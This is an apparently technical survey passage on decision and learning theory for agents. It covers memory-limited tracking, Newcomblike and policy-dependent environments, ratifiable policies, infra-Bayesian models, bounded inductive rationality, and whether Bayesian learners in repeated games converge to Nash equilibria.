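Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, calculate the value of memory for an agent that follows a changing number. In each step, the agent receives a noisy observation, updates its memory and estimates the number's current value. Its memory may contain on average at most B bits of information about past observations. The best agent shrinks the ordinary optimal estimate towards zero and adds a calculated amount of noise. If the number has variance 1 and the mean squared error with unlimited memory is e, the best possible error is

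e + (1 − e)/4ᴮ.

For example, let the number in each step be 0.9 times its last value plus fresh noise, with a long-run variance of 1, and let the observation noise also have variance 1. The formula then gives:

| Information in memory | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 0.48 |
| 2 bits | 0.35 |
| 3 bits | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 |

An agent that stops updating its memory eventually has an error of at least 1, however much it has stored, because old observations carry almost no information about the current value. One bit that the agent keeps up to date is therefore more useful than an unlimited record that it no longer updates.

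An agent with limited capacity can also do best by ignoring part of the world. Suppose the optimal estimates of two independent targets have variances of 1 and 0.1. The agent should use its first 1.66 bits entirely on the first target, because the error it can still remove there stays above 0.1 until then. These results assume that the agent already knows how the targets move, so they concern what to remember rather than how to learn an unknown environment. Wen and colleagues also cite 2007 work by Sutton and others in which tracking was valuable even though the environment's rules never changed, because the agent saw only part of the environment's state.

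*The World Is Bigger!* proposes an objective called *interactivity*, under which an agent must always keep learning. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so when given its past behaviour. It is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. These lengths are generally uncomputable, so the practical version compares the errors of a predictor frozen in its present state with those of one that keeps learning. The paper proves that an agent maximising interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because the two sets of errors are identical if the predictor stops learning. It doesn't show that an agent seeking ordinary reward has to keep learning.

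The accompanying experiment tested whether neural networks can sustain interactivity when the agent observes only its own actions. A deep network chose the actions, and a linear predictor learned to forecast them. When the deep network used ReLU, a common nonlinearity, its interactivity collapsed and its actions showed no predictable structure. A deep network without nonlinearities sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor could track while it kept learning but could follow only briefly once frozen. Making this network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

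## What happens when the environment predicts the agent?

An agent with a small memory can do well in an environment that reacts to its past actions. A *policy-dependent environment* also reacts to the policy from which the agent will draw its next action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1 and an opaque box that contains either $10 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor put $10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. These are the payoffs that Aryal and colleagues use:

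| Agent's action | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Whatever the predictor expected, two-boxing pays 1 more. But suppose the predictor is right with probability α, whichever action the agent takes. One-boxing then earns 10α on average. Two-boxing earns 1 when the predictor is right and 11 when it is wrong, for an average of α + 11(1 − α) = 11 − 10α. One-boxing is better if

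10α > 11 − 10α, which means α > 0.55.

With an accuracy of 90%, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2.

This version is easy for a learner. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, an ordinary Markov decision process describes the problem. Each action has a fixed average reward, so the agent only has to try both. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that unmodified learning algorithms found the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem, as we would expect if the payoffs depended on the action in this way.

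The problem is harder if the predictor reads the agent's policy and the agent draws its action afterwards. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 1, so two-boxing is the better action under every policy. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 1) = 1 + 9p,

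which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a maker of autonomous cars that compares careful and aggressive driving by choosing a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may perform better in the trial. But once many of these cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off. The trial measured the value of careful actions under a mixed policy, which can differ from the value of a policy of always being careful.

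In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to self-reflect to perform well on average across many such environments.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as its state and action. They study *value-based* learners, which estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state and choose the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

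A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the environment is responding to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box would get 11 by taking both boxes.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner's choices become greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. If the policy converged to one that sometimes took an inferior action, the learner would eventually estimate that another action was better and stop taking the inferior one, so the policy could not have converged there. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they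 explore every action forever, use suitable step sizes, and face an environment that responds continuously to changes in the policy. Every environment that responds continuously has at least one ratifiable policy.

If the learner eventually stops exploring, it only needs to be indifferent among the actions it still takes. Any deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, including always one-boxing.

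The theorem limits where a learner's policy can converge, but a learner can still one-box in most rounds. Consider an *ε-greedy* learner, which explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose ε is 1% and each estimate is the average of past rewards. While the learner mostly one-boxes, one-boxing earns about 9.9 and the occasional exploratory two-boxing earns about 10.9. Once the estimate for two-boxing rises above 9.9, the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor then usually leaves the box empty, so the learner earns about 1.1, the estimate for two-boxing falls, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. It takes about nine exploratory successes to make up for one such failure, so the learner deliberately two-boxes only about once in 900 rounds. Its policy never converges, but it earns almost 10 per round.

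A learner that starts out two-boxing can keep doing so indefinitely, because its exploratory one-boxing earns only about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for two-boxing.

### Learners that miss the optimum or never settle

In *Death in Damascus*, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and is waiting in one of the cities. The agent gets 0 if it meets Death and 10 otherwise. The best policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge to this policy. With ε at 1%, it earns only about 0.2 per round, even if it visits both cities equally often over time.

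A *softmax* learner can do better because its action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/temperature) and gradually lowers the temperature. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

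Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct an environment with three actions where the only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, but a softmax learner close to that policy tends to drift away from it. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learner, its policy almost surely never converges.

Even a learner that converges to a ratifiable policy can do very badly. In one of their examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The second action earns −100(p − 1/2)², and the first earns 1 more. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But because the first action earns 1 more whatever p is, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24.

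Another example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock scores 0, because every round is a draw. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves with equal probability, which scores −3 per round on average. In experiments, the learners' choices oscillated. Bell and colleagues conjecture that a slow-cooling softmax learner never settles on a policy in this game, and that an ε-greedy learner doesn't even settle on fixed long-run frequencies.

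Ratifiability is more useful in zero-sum games. If an opponent sees the agent's policy and always plays a best response, only maximin policies can be ratifiable.

These difficulties arise because the learners assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such learners usually converge to the best policy they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner could follow each policy for a while, let the predictor respond to it and record the average reward. It would find that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 1.

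### A predictor that expects the last action

Now suppose the agent faces the two boxes repeatedly, and the predictor simply expects it to do whatever it did in the previous round. Ignoring the first round, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 |
| Alternate | 5.5 |
| Always two-box | 1 |

An alternating agent finds the opaque box empty when it one-boxes and full when it two-boxes, so it earns 0 and 11 in turn. But in every round the contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so two-boxing earns 1 more than one-boxing would.

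With this predictor, the problem is an ordinary environment with memory. The agent's last action, which is part of the history, determines what is in the box, and the agent's present policy has no further effect. We can therefore describe the problem as a Markov decision process with two states, "box full" and "box empty". One-boxing lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next reward by 10, so it is the better action in both states whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.1.

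Exp3 still fails here for the same reason it failed against tit-for-tat. Each round of one-boxing adds 1 to its best-in-hindsight regret, so it ends up two-boxing almost all the time and earns about 1 per round.

The methods that worked against tit-for-tat also work here. A learner that repeats each action for a block of rounds finds that one-boxing is better if the blocks last at least three rounds. Dong and colleagues' optimistic Q-learning agent learns to one-box if its memory contains its last action.

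The problem becomes harder if the predictor has a longer memory. Suppose it fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last 100 rounds in which the agent one-boxed. One-boxing then reduces the immediate reward by 1 and adds 0.1 to the expected reward in each of the next 100 rounds. An agent benefits from one-boxing only if its discount factor is above about 0.91. Trials also have to be longer. An agent that has always two-boxed and tries one-boxing for 20 rounds averages only 0.95 per round in the trial, so one-boxing looks slightly worse than two-boxing.

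Repetition helps in these cases because the predictor relies on past actions. If the predictor could read the agent's current policy in every round, the repeated problem would still be policy-dependent.

### Describing a predictor with an incomplete model

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent a predictor that reads its policy, even without a model of how the predictor works. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the sequence that introduced infra-Bayesianism, represents the predictor as a set of ordinary environments. Each has one possible policy built in as the prediction. If the agent acts against that prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome with infinite reward.

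The infinite reward rules out wrong predictions. An agent that follows the maximin rule considers only the worst environment for each policy, and an environment that might lead to Nirvana is never the worst. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set contains two environments:

| Agent's policy | Built-in prediction: one-box | Built-in prediction: two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
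| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore one-boxes. Without Nirvana, the worst cases would be 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent would two-box.

For a single problem that the agent already understands, this construction only puts the answer in by hand, since we could simply have deleted the two cells where the prediction is wrong. Its main benefit is that it turns a predictor into an incomplete model, which an agent can include in its prior alongside models of other regularities. The post also proves that the agent can do without Nirvana by using a model that gives each policy its own set of possible outcome distributions, with the wrong predictions already removed.

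The post proves that this method gives the right answer for any single policy-dependent environment, provided that what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on the present. For example, the theorem covers a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to one-box forever. In the second case, planning to two-box even once, however far in the future, would empty the box now.

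### Pseudocausality

The Nirvana construction works only if the agent has some chance of exposing a wrong prediction. In *counterfactual mugging*, which meets this condition, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. A policy of paying earns ($1,000 − $100)/2 = $450 on average, while a policy of refusing earns nothing.

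If an environment has a built-in prediction that the agent would refuse to pay, an agent that pays after tails contradicts it with probability 1/2. That environment therefore can't be the worst case for the policy of paying, and the agent is guaranteed an average of $450. The infra-Bayesian update still counts the value of the heads branch after the coin lands tails, so the agent pays.

*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* uses this problem to distinguish infra-Bayesianism from evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. Both theories recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But an evidential agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed tails, because it then compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

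*Transparent Newcomb* shows where the construction fails. Both boxes are now transparent. One contains $1, and the predictor puts $100 in the other if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the $100. With a perfect predictor, the best policy is to one-box if the second box is full and two-box if it is empty, which earns $100.

But suppose the built-in prediction is "always two-box", so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box, two-boxes as predicted, and earns $1. It would have contradicted the prediction if the box had been full, but it never sees a full box. The worst case for the best policy is therefore $1, the same as for always two-boxing, so the agent has no reason to prefer the best policy.

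*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls the condition that fails here *pseudocausality*. Suppose a model allows some distribution of outcomes for one policy, and a second policy would take the same actions in every history with positive probability under that distribution. A pseudocausal model must then allow the distribution for the second policy too. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that always two-boxes can find the box empty and take both boxes. The best policy also takes both boxes on seeing an empty box, so a pseudocausal model must allow this outcome for it too, even though a perfect predictor would have filled the box.

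The condition excludes problems in which an agent must accept a loss in a good situation for it to arise, and a wrong prediction can prevent it from arising. It permits problems in which an agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent it. For example, a blackmailer might threaten only people it expects to pay. If it wrongly expects an agent to pay, it makes the threat, and the agent can prove it wrong by refusing.

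A small chance of error makes transparent Newcomb pseudocausal. If the predictor fills or empties the box incorrectly 1% of the time, the agent sees a full box with probability 1% even when the built-in prediction is "always two-box", and it can contradict that prediction by one-boxing. The best policy then guarantees an average of $99.01. This argument works only if Nirvana is extremely valuable. A finite Nirvana reward would have to exceed about $9,800 here to prevent the wrong prediction from being the worst case.

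The post can also handle the perfect predictor by giving impossible situations an infinitesimal probability, which is enough for Nirvana to rule out the wrong prediction. It is less clear whether a learning agent should use this fix. A learner has to discard a model when it observes something impossible under that model, but it may have to keep planning with a model that such an observation has just refuted in order to follow the best policy in perfect transparent Newcomb.

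On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. That is a fair description for pseudocausal problems once the agent has the right model. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its own analysis cheating in a sense, because it assumes such a model without showing that an agent could learn it. The post proves that if some family of policies can learn every model in a collection as the horizon grows, then the optimal policies for a prior over that collection learn them too. It leaves open which collections of predictors meet this condition.

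### The 2026 Newcomb experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with the payoffs given earlier. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing, and its accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which amounts to random guessing, to 1. The average reward of a policy is

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The agent compared a range of values for p and chose the best. It always one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and always two-boxed when α was below 0.55. Its average rewards over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

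The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that an agent that evaluates whole policies can calculate the right answer, but not that such an agent could discover a predictor from experience. The experiment also did not test the maximin rule, because each policy has a single expected reward once α is known.

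The rule would matter if the agent knew only that α lay between 0.5 and 0.9. Always one-boxing would guarantee an average of at least 5, and always two-boxing an average of at least 2. The agent could guarantee an average of 5.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose, because the predictor would predict one-boxing half the time whatever its accuracy.

### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard for learners that does not depend on what untaken actions would have earned. They illustrate the need for it with a choice between two options. Option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that could work out everything about its own program would know which option it was going to choose, and would therefore prefer the other.

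A deterministic agent also can't have low best-in-hindsight regret here, because it falls short by 1/2 in every round. If it takes A, it gets 1/2 when B would supposedly have given 1, and if it takes B, it gets 0 when A would have given 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues instead have the agent choose an option in each round and estimate the reward it will receive. Each hypothesis also recommends an option and states a reward for it, which they call its promise. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

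- In the long run, its average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The total amount by which rewards in these tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis recommends A and promises 1/2. Its promise is always correct, so the agent can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often. The agent must therefore earn at least 1/2 on average, which requires taking A in almost every round.

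By the same argument, such an agent learns to one-box against a perfect predictor of its current action. One-boxing always earns the promised 10, but whenever the agent tests a promise of 11 for two-boxing, it earns only 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. Suppose we rescale rewards so that the maximum is 1, and give the two-boxing hypothesis an allowance of 1/n in round n. Over a million rounds, its allowance adds up to about 14. It loses at least 0.8 in most failed tests, so the agent tests it fewer than about 20 times.

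The agent needs slightly more computation than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is generally unavoidable. If the agent were as easy to compute as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, so the agent would never test that hypothesis. The guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how quickly an agent will learn to one-box.

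Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that agents can achieve low best-in-hindsight regret by randomising independently of the environment, but they doubt that low regret is the right goal. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes the first option with probability p. This option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is worth p/4 more. The agent earns the most, 3/4, by always taking the first option. But its expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest when it always takes the second option and earns only 1/4.

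Their own standard has a different limitation, because they deliberately define the agent's aim as maximising the present reward, whatever the effect on later decisions. Against the predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last action, a hypothesis can recommend two-boxing and base its promise on that action, promising 11 after one-boxing and 1 after two-boxing. These promises are always correct, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high. If the agent one-boxes in a share f of rounds, the promises average 10f + 1 but its rewards average 10f + 1 − f. The agent would then overestimate its reward by at least f per round, so f must shrink to zero. The same agent that learns to one-box against a perfect predictor of its present action therefore learns to two-box against this predictor, and earns 1 per round instead of 10.

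## What happens when several learners model one another in repeated play?

In Newcomb's problem, only one side predicts the other. When two learners play a game repeatedly, each tries to predict an opponent whose behaviour changes as it learns. Game theorists ask whether such players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the policies the others actually follow. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

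### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players get close to a Nash equilibrium under the demanding condition that every player's prior contains a grain of truth. This means that each prior gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. The players repeat the same game forever, see all past moves and know their own payoffs. Each player updates its prior over the others' policies by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted reward. Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play is almost indistinguishable from play in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

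Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, go through an example that Kalai and Lehrer discussed. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that the other follows one of the policies g₀, g₁, g₂, … or g∞. Policy gₜ cooperates until round t or the first defection, then defects forever. Policy g∞ defects only after someone has defected.

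Suppose each player gives g∞ a probability of at least 1/4, the discount factor is 0.9, and the payoffs are those used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects). If the opponent follows g∞, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If not, cooperating until the opponent defects is worth at least 9, from a reward of 0 now and 1 in every later round. The expected value of this strategy is therefore at least 30/4 + 9 × 3/4 = 14.25. Defecting now is worth at most 5 + 9 = 14, so the player cooperates. As long as the opponent also cooperates, the probability of g∞ never falls, so the player keeps cooperating. Both players are then following g∞, so each prior contains a grain of truth.

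If a player's prior instead makes them nearly certain that the opponent will defect in round 10, they defect in round 9, and both players then defect forever. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibrium play in this game, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not determine which one the players will reach.

### How beliefs merge with the truth

The proof starts from a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let μ be the true distribution over histories and M a player's forecast before the game starts. If the player's prior gives μ a weight of w, then M(h) ≥ wμ(h) for every history h, so the ratio M(h)/μ(h) never falls below w. When the history is drawn from μ, the ratio does not rise on average from one round to the next, and because it is also positive, it converges with probability 1. If M and μ kept disagreeing about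 the future, the ratio would keep moving, so the disagreement must shrink to zero.

The player's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities for the entire future, including events such as "we will both cooperate forever". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that this holds even when the other players are still learning, because the theorem does not assume that the future resembles the past. The log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures also limits the number of bad forecasts. If w is 1/1,000 and the opponent has two possible moves, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast for the next move is off by more than 0.1 is at most ln(1,000)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 345.

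Merging affects only beliefs about histories that occur. Suppose player 1 keeps cooperating because it wrongly expects player 2 to punish a defection forever. Since player 1 never defects, it never sees evidence that would correct this belief. Kalai and Lehrer call the result a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs and those beliefs are right about everything that happens.

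In a repeated game with known payoffs, the theorem still holds despite the false belief. With two players, we can show this by changing player 2's policy so that it responds to a defection as player 1 expects. The change doesn't affect any move the players actually make, because the defection never happens. If we also change player 1's policy to match player 2's beliefs, each policy becomes a best reply to the other. The observed play is therefore that of a Nash equilibrium, even if the players' real policies do not form one.

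### How the best reply escapes the class

The class in the Prisoner's Dilemma example is very small and hard to enlarge without losing the grain of truth property. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat is enough to break that property.

Suppose a player defects and the opponent then defects too. The opponent may be following tit-for-tat or one of the unforgiving policies, and the player could find out by cooperating for two rounds. If the opponent follows tit-for-tat, cooperating earns 0 now and 3 in every later round, which is worth 27. If the opponent never forgives, the player earns 0 twice and then 1 per round by defecting again, which is worth 8.1. Defecting forever is worth 10, so the test is worthwhile if tit-for-tat has a probability above about 10%. But no policy in the enlarged class ever cooperates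 right after the opponent has defected, so when the test is worthwhile, the player's best reply to its beliefs about the class lies outside the class.

Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem, because once player 2 considers that policy possible, its beliefs change and its best reply may change too. Player 1 then needs to consider player 2's new policy, which changes player 1's best reply, and so on. The class of policies has to be a fixed point that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

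### Matching pennies and the impossibility theorems

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the choices are the same, and the other player wins a point if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss fair coins.

If both players choose deterministically, at least one of them predicts the other's move wrongly in every round. The matcher copies the move it expects and the other player avoids the move it expects, so if both predictions were right, the two moves would have to be both the same and different.

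John Nachbar proved more general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, no class of policies can meet all of the following conditions:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
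- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

Nachbar's theorem applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player would rather move second, after seeing the opponent's move, than move first. This includes matching pennies but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is always better in a single round, so the earlier example does not contradict the theorem.

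Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another impossibility theorem in 2001. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only when two actions are exactly equally good. Suppose a match on heads is worth 1.01 points instead of 1. If the matcher cares only about the current round, it is indifferent only when it expects heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. At 0.4976 it chooses heads. If the small changes to the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that the players' beliefs ever make them exactly indifferent is zero. The players then choose deterministically, so either they fail to learn to predict each other or they miss the chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

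### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues built a large class of policies that avoids these obstacles, using the reflective oracle that also allows Kusum's predictor to learn partial patterns. This oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle. The class consists of every policy that a program can compute with the oracle's help, so it includes all the ordinary computable policies.

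With the oracle, an agent can compute a Bayesian mixture over the class. It can also compute the value of each action under that mixture to any desired precision, because discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. But if two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can't determine which to take by refining its approximations.

The oracle resolves this. For two actions with values V(heads) and V(tails) between 0 and 1, consider a program that outputs 1 with probability

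(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2.

The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and chooses heads if the answer is yes. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the answer is always yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is a best reply. This policy is in the class.

Matching pennies shows why the players choose randomly. Suppose two players who know each other's programs choose in this way, and each cares only about the current round. If the oracle made the matcher choose heads more than half the time, the other player would strictly prefer tails. The matcher would then also prefer tails, so the oracle would have had to make it choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each player chooses heads exactly half the time.

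Wyeth and colleagues explain why the impossibility theorems don't apply to the class. The class violates Nachbar's condition on deterministic policies. One of its members queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. This policy differs from every deterministic policy in the class, because each of those appears at some position t in the list of programs and the two differ in round t. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines how to count programs that never produce an output, which can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

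In this construction, the players' random behaviour depends on an oracle that settles all their beliefs together, and every player must use the same oracle. This is a weak point if the construction is meant to describe real players. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

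They also argue that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on players who do not know the game. They fill the gap by constructing a policy ζ within the class that gives every sequence of moves at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. If Bayesian players in a known repeated game use ζ to forecast each opponent's moves, opinions merge and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

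### Players who do not know the game

Knowing the payoffs is essential. Leike and colleagues consider two Bayesian players in matching pennies who don't know the rules or even that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other player always chooses heads. The matcher wins 2/3 of the rounds but could win all of them by always choosing heads. The other player could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads.

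Both players can continue this way forever if each has a *dogmatic* prior, one that makes it very likely that any change of policy will permanently reduce its reward to zero. For the player who wins a third of the rounds, a probability above about 2/3 is enough, because changing policy then has an expected reward of less than 1/3 per round. The player never changes its policy, so it never discovers its mistake, even though its prior gives the true environment positive probability. A player who knew the rules could not hold this belief, because choosing by coin toss wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

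Thompson sampling restores convergence. In the version used here, the agent draws a hypothesis and acts on it for a whole horizon before drawing again. The horizon is long enough to cover nearly all the remaining discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, covering 99% of it takes 459 steps. If a player thinks there is a 1% chance that a change of policy is harmless, it will act on that hypothesis about once in 100 draws and learn whether the change is harmless.

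Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, meaning the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from the same history tends to zero. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player in the class has this property, the probability that each is playing an ε-best reply tends to 1. The result holds in any multi-player environment that a program with the oracle can compute, not only in repeated games. The players may still be wrong about histories they never reach.

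The benchmark weakens this guarantee. An agent that tries one defection against g∞ and then defects forever meets the standard, even though its experiment has lowered its payoff by 2 points per round. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gets a stronger result for environments that always allow an agent to recover from mistakes, where the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps.

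### How hard these players are to compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answers. In general, nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike shows that AIXI is not limit-computable.

The program searches through larger and larger tables. A table of size k contains answers to the first k possible questions, each a probability in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. To check a table, the program runs the machines in those questions for k steps and looks for contradictions. It extends a table that passes and backtracks when no extension works. This construction proves that such players exist, but it is not a practical way to build them because there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for k = 10.

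Wyeth and colleagues show that all their players are also limit-computable, including Thompson samplers that converge to ε-best replies in every computable game. Thompson sampling requires prior weights that add up to exactly one and that a program can calculate to any precision. Solomonoff's usual weights, based on program length, add up to less than one, so they don't qualify. The convergence theorems give no bound on how many rounds the players need.

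### Learners that predict their own actions

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have hypotheses about whole universes, including their own policies. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they can treat their choices as evidence about what a similar player will do, as evidential decision theory recommends.

The paper's version of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem again requires a grain of truth, this time about the whole universe, and requires that each agent never completely rule out any of its own actions. Play then converges to an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs and those beliefs predict actual play to within ε. An agent's beliefs may link its own action to the others' actions.

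These agents can cooperate where Kalai and Lehrer's players would defect. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Each gives a prior probability α to facing an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from a list. The two always make the same move, which gradually convinces each of them that the other is a copy. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from the list would defect k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

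α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

In the paper's example, the agents defect until this probability exceeds 1/2 and then cooperate forever. Suppose α is 10% and mₖ is 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. The probability reaches 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four, so the agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 4%, the probability would never exceed 46%, so they would defect forever.

The outcome again depends on the prior. The paper argues for a large α because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument applies better to copies than to unrelated agents. The equilibrium concept is more permissive, since it allows two players to cooperate because each believes "if I defected, so would my opponent". If neither ever defects, nothing tests this belief, whether or not the players are alike.

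To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper proves the existence of a new oracle that answers queries about the agents' own universal predictor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign the probability lost in non-halting programs to arbitrary outcomes. In exchange, each program must limit its number of queries for the next bit before making any of them, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The oracle also works for only one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle works for players with different priors. The definition does not limit how hard the new oracle may be to compute.

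### What incomplete models guarantee in zero-sum games

Infra-Bayesian players don't need a shared oracle in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, for example, a player can use an incomplete model that allows for any opponent who can't predict the player's coin tosses. This model is true of every such opponent, however complex, so the grain-of-truth problem doesn't arise. The player tosses a fair coin and wins half the rounds on average.

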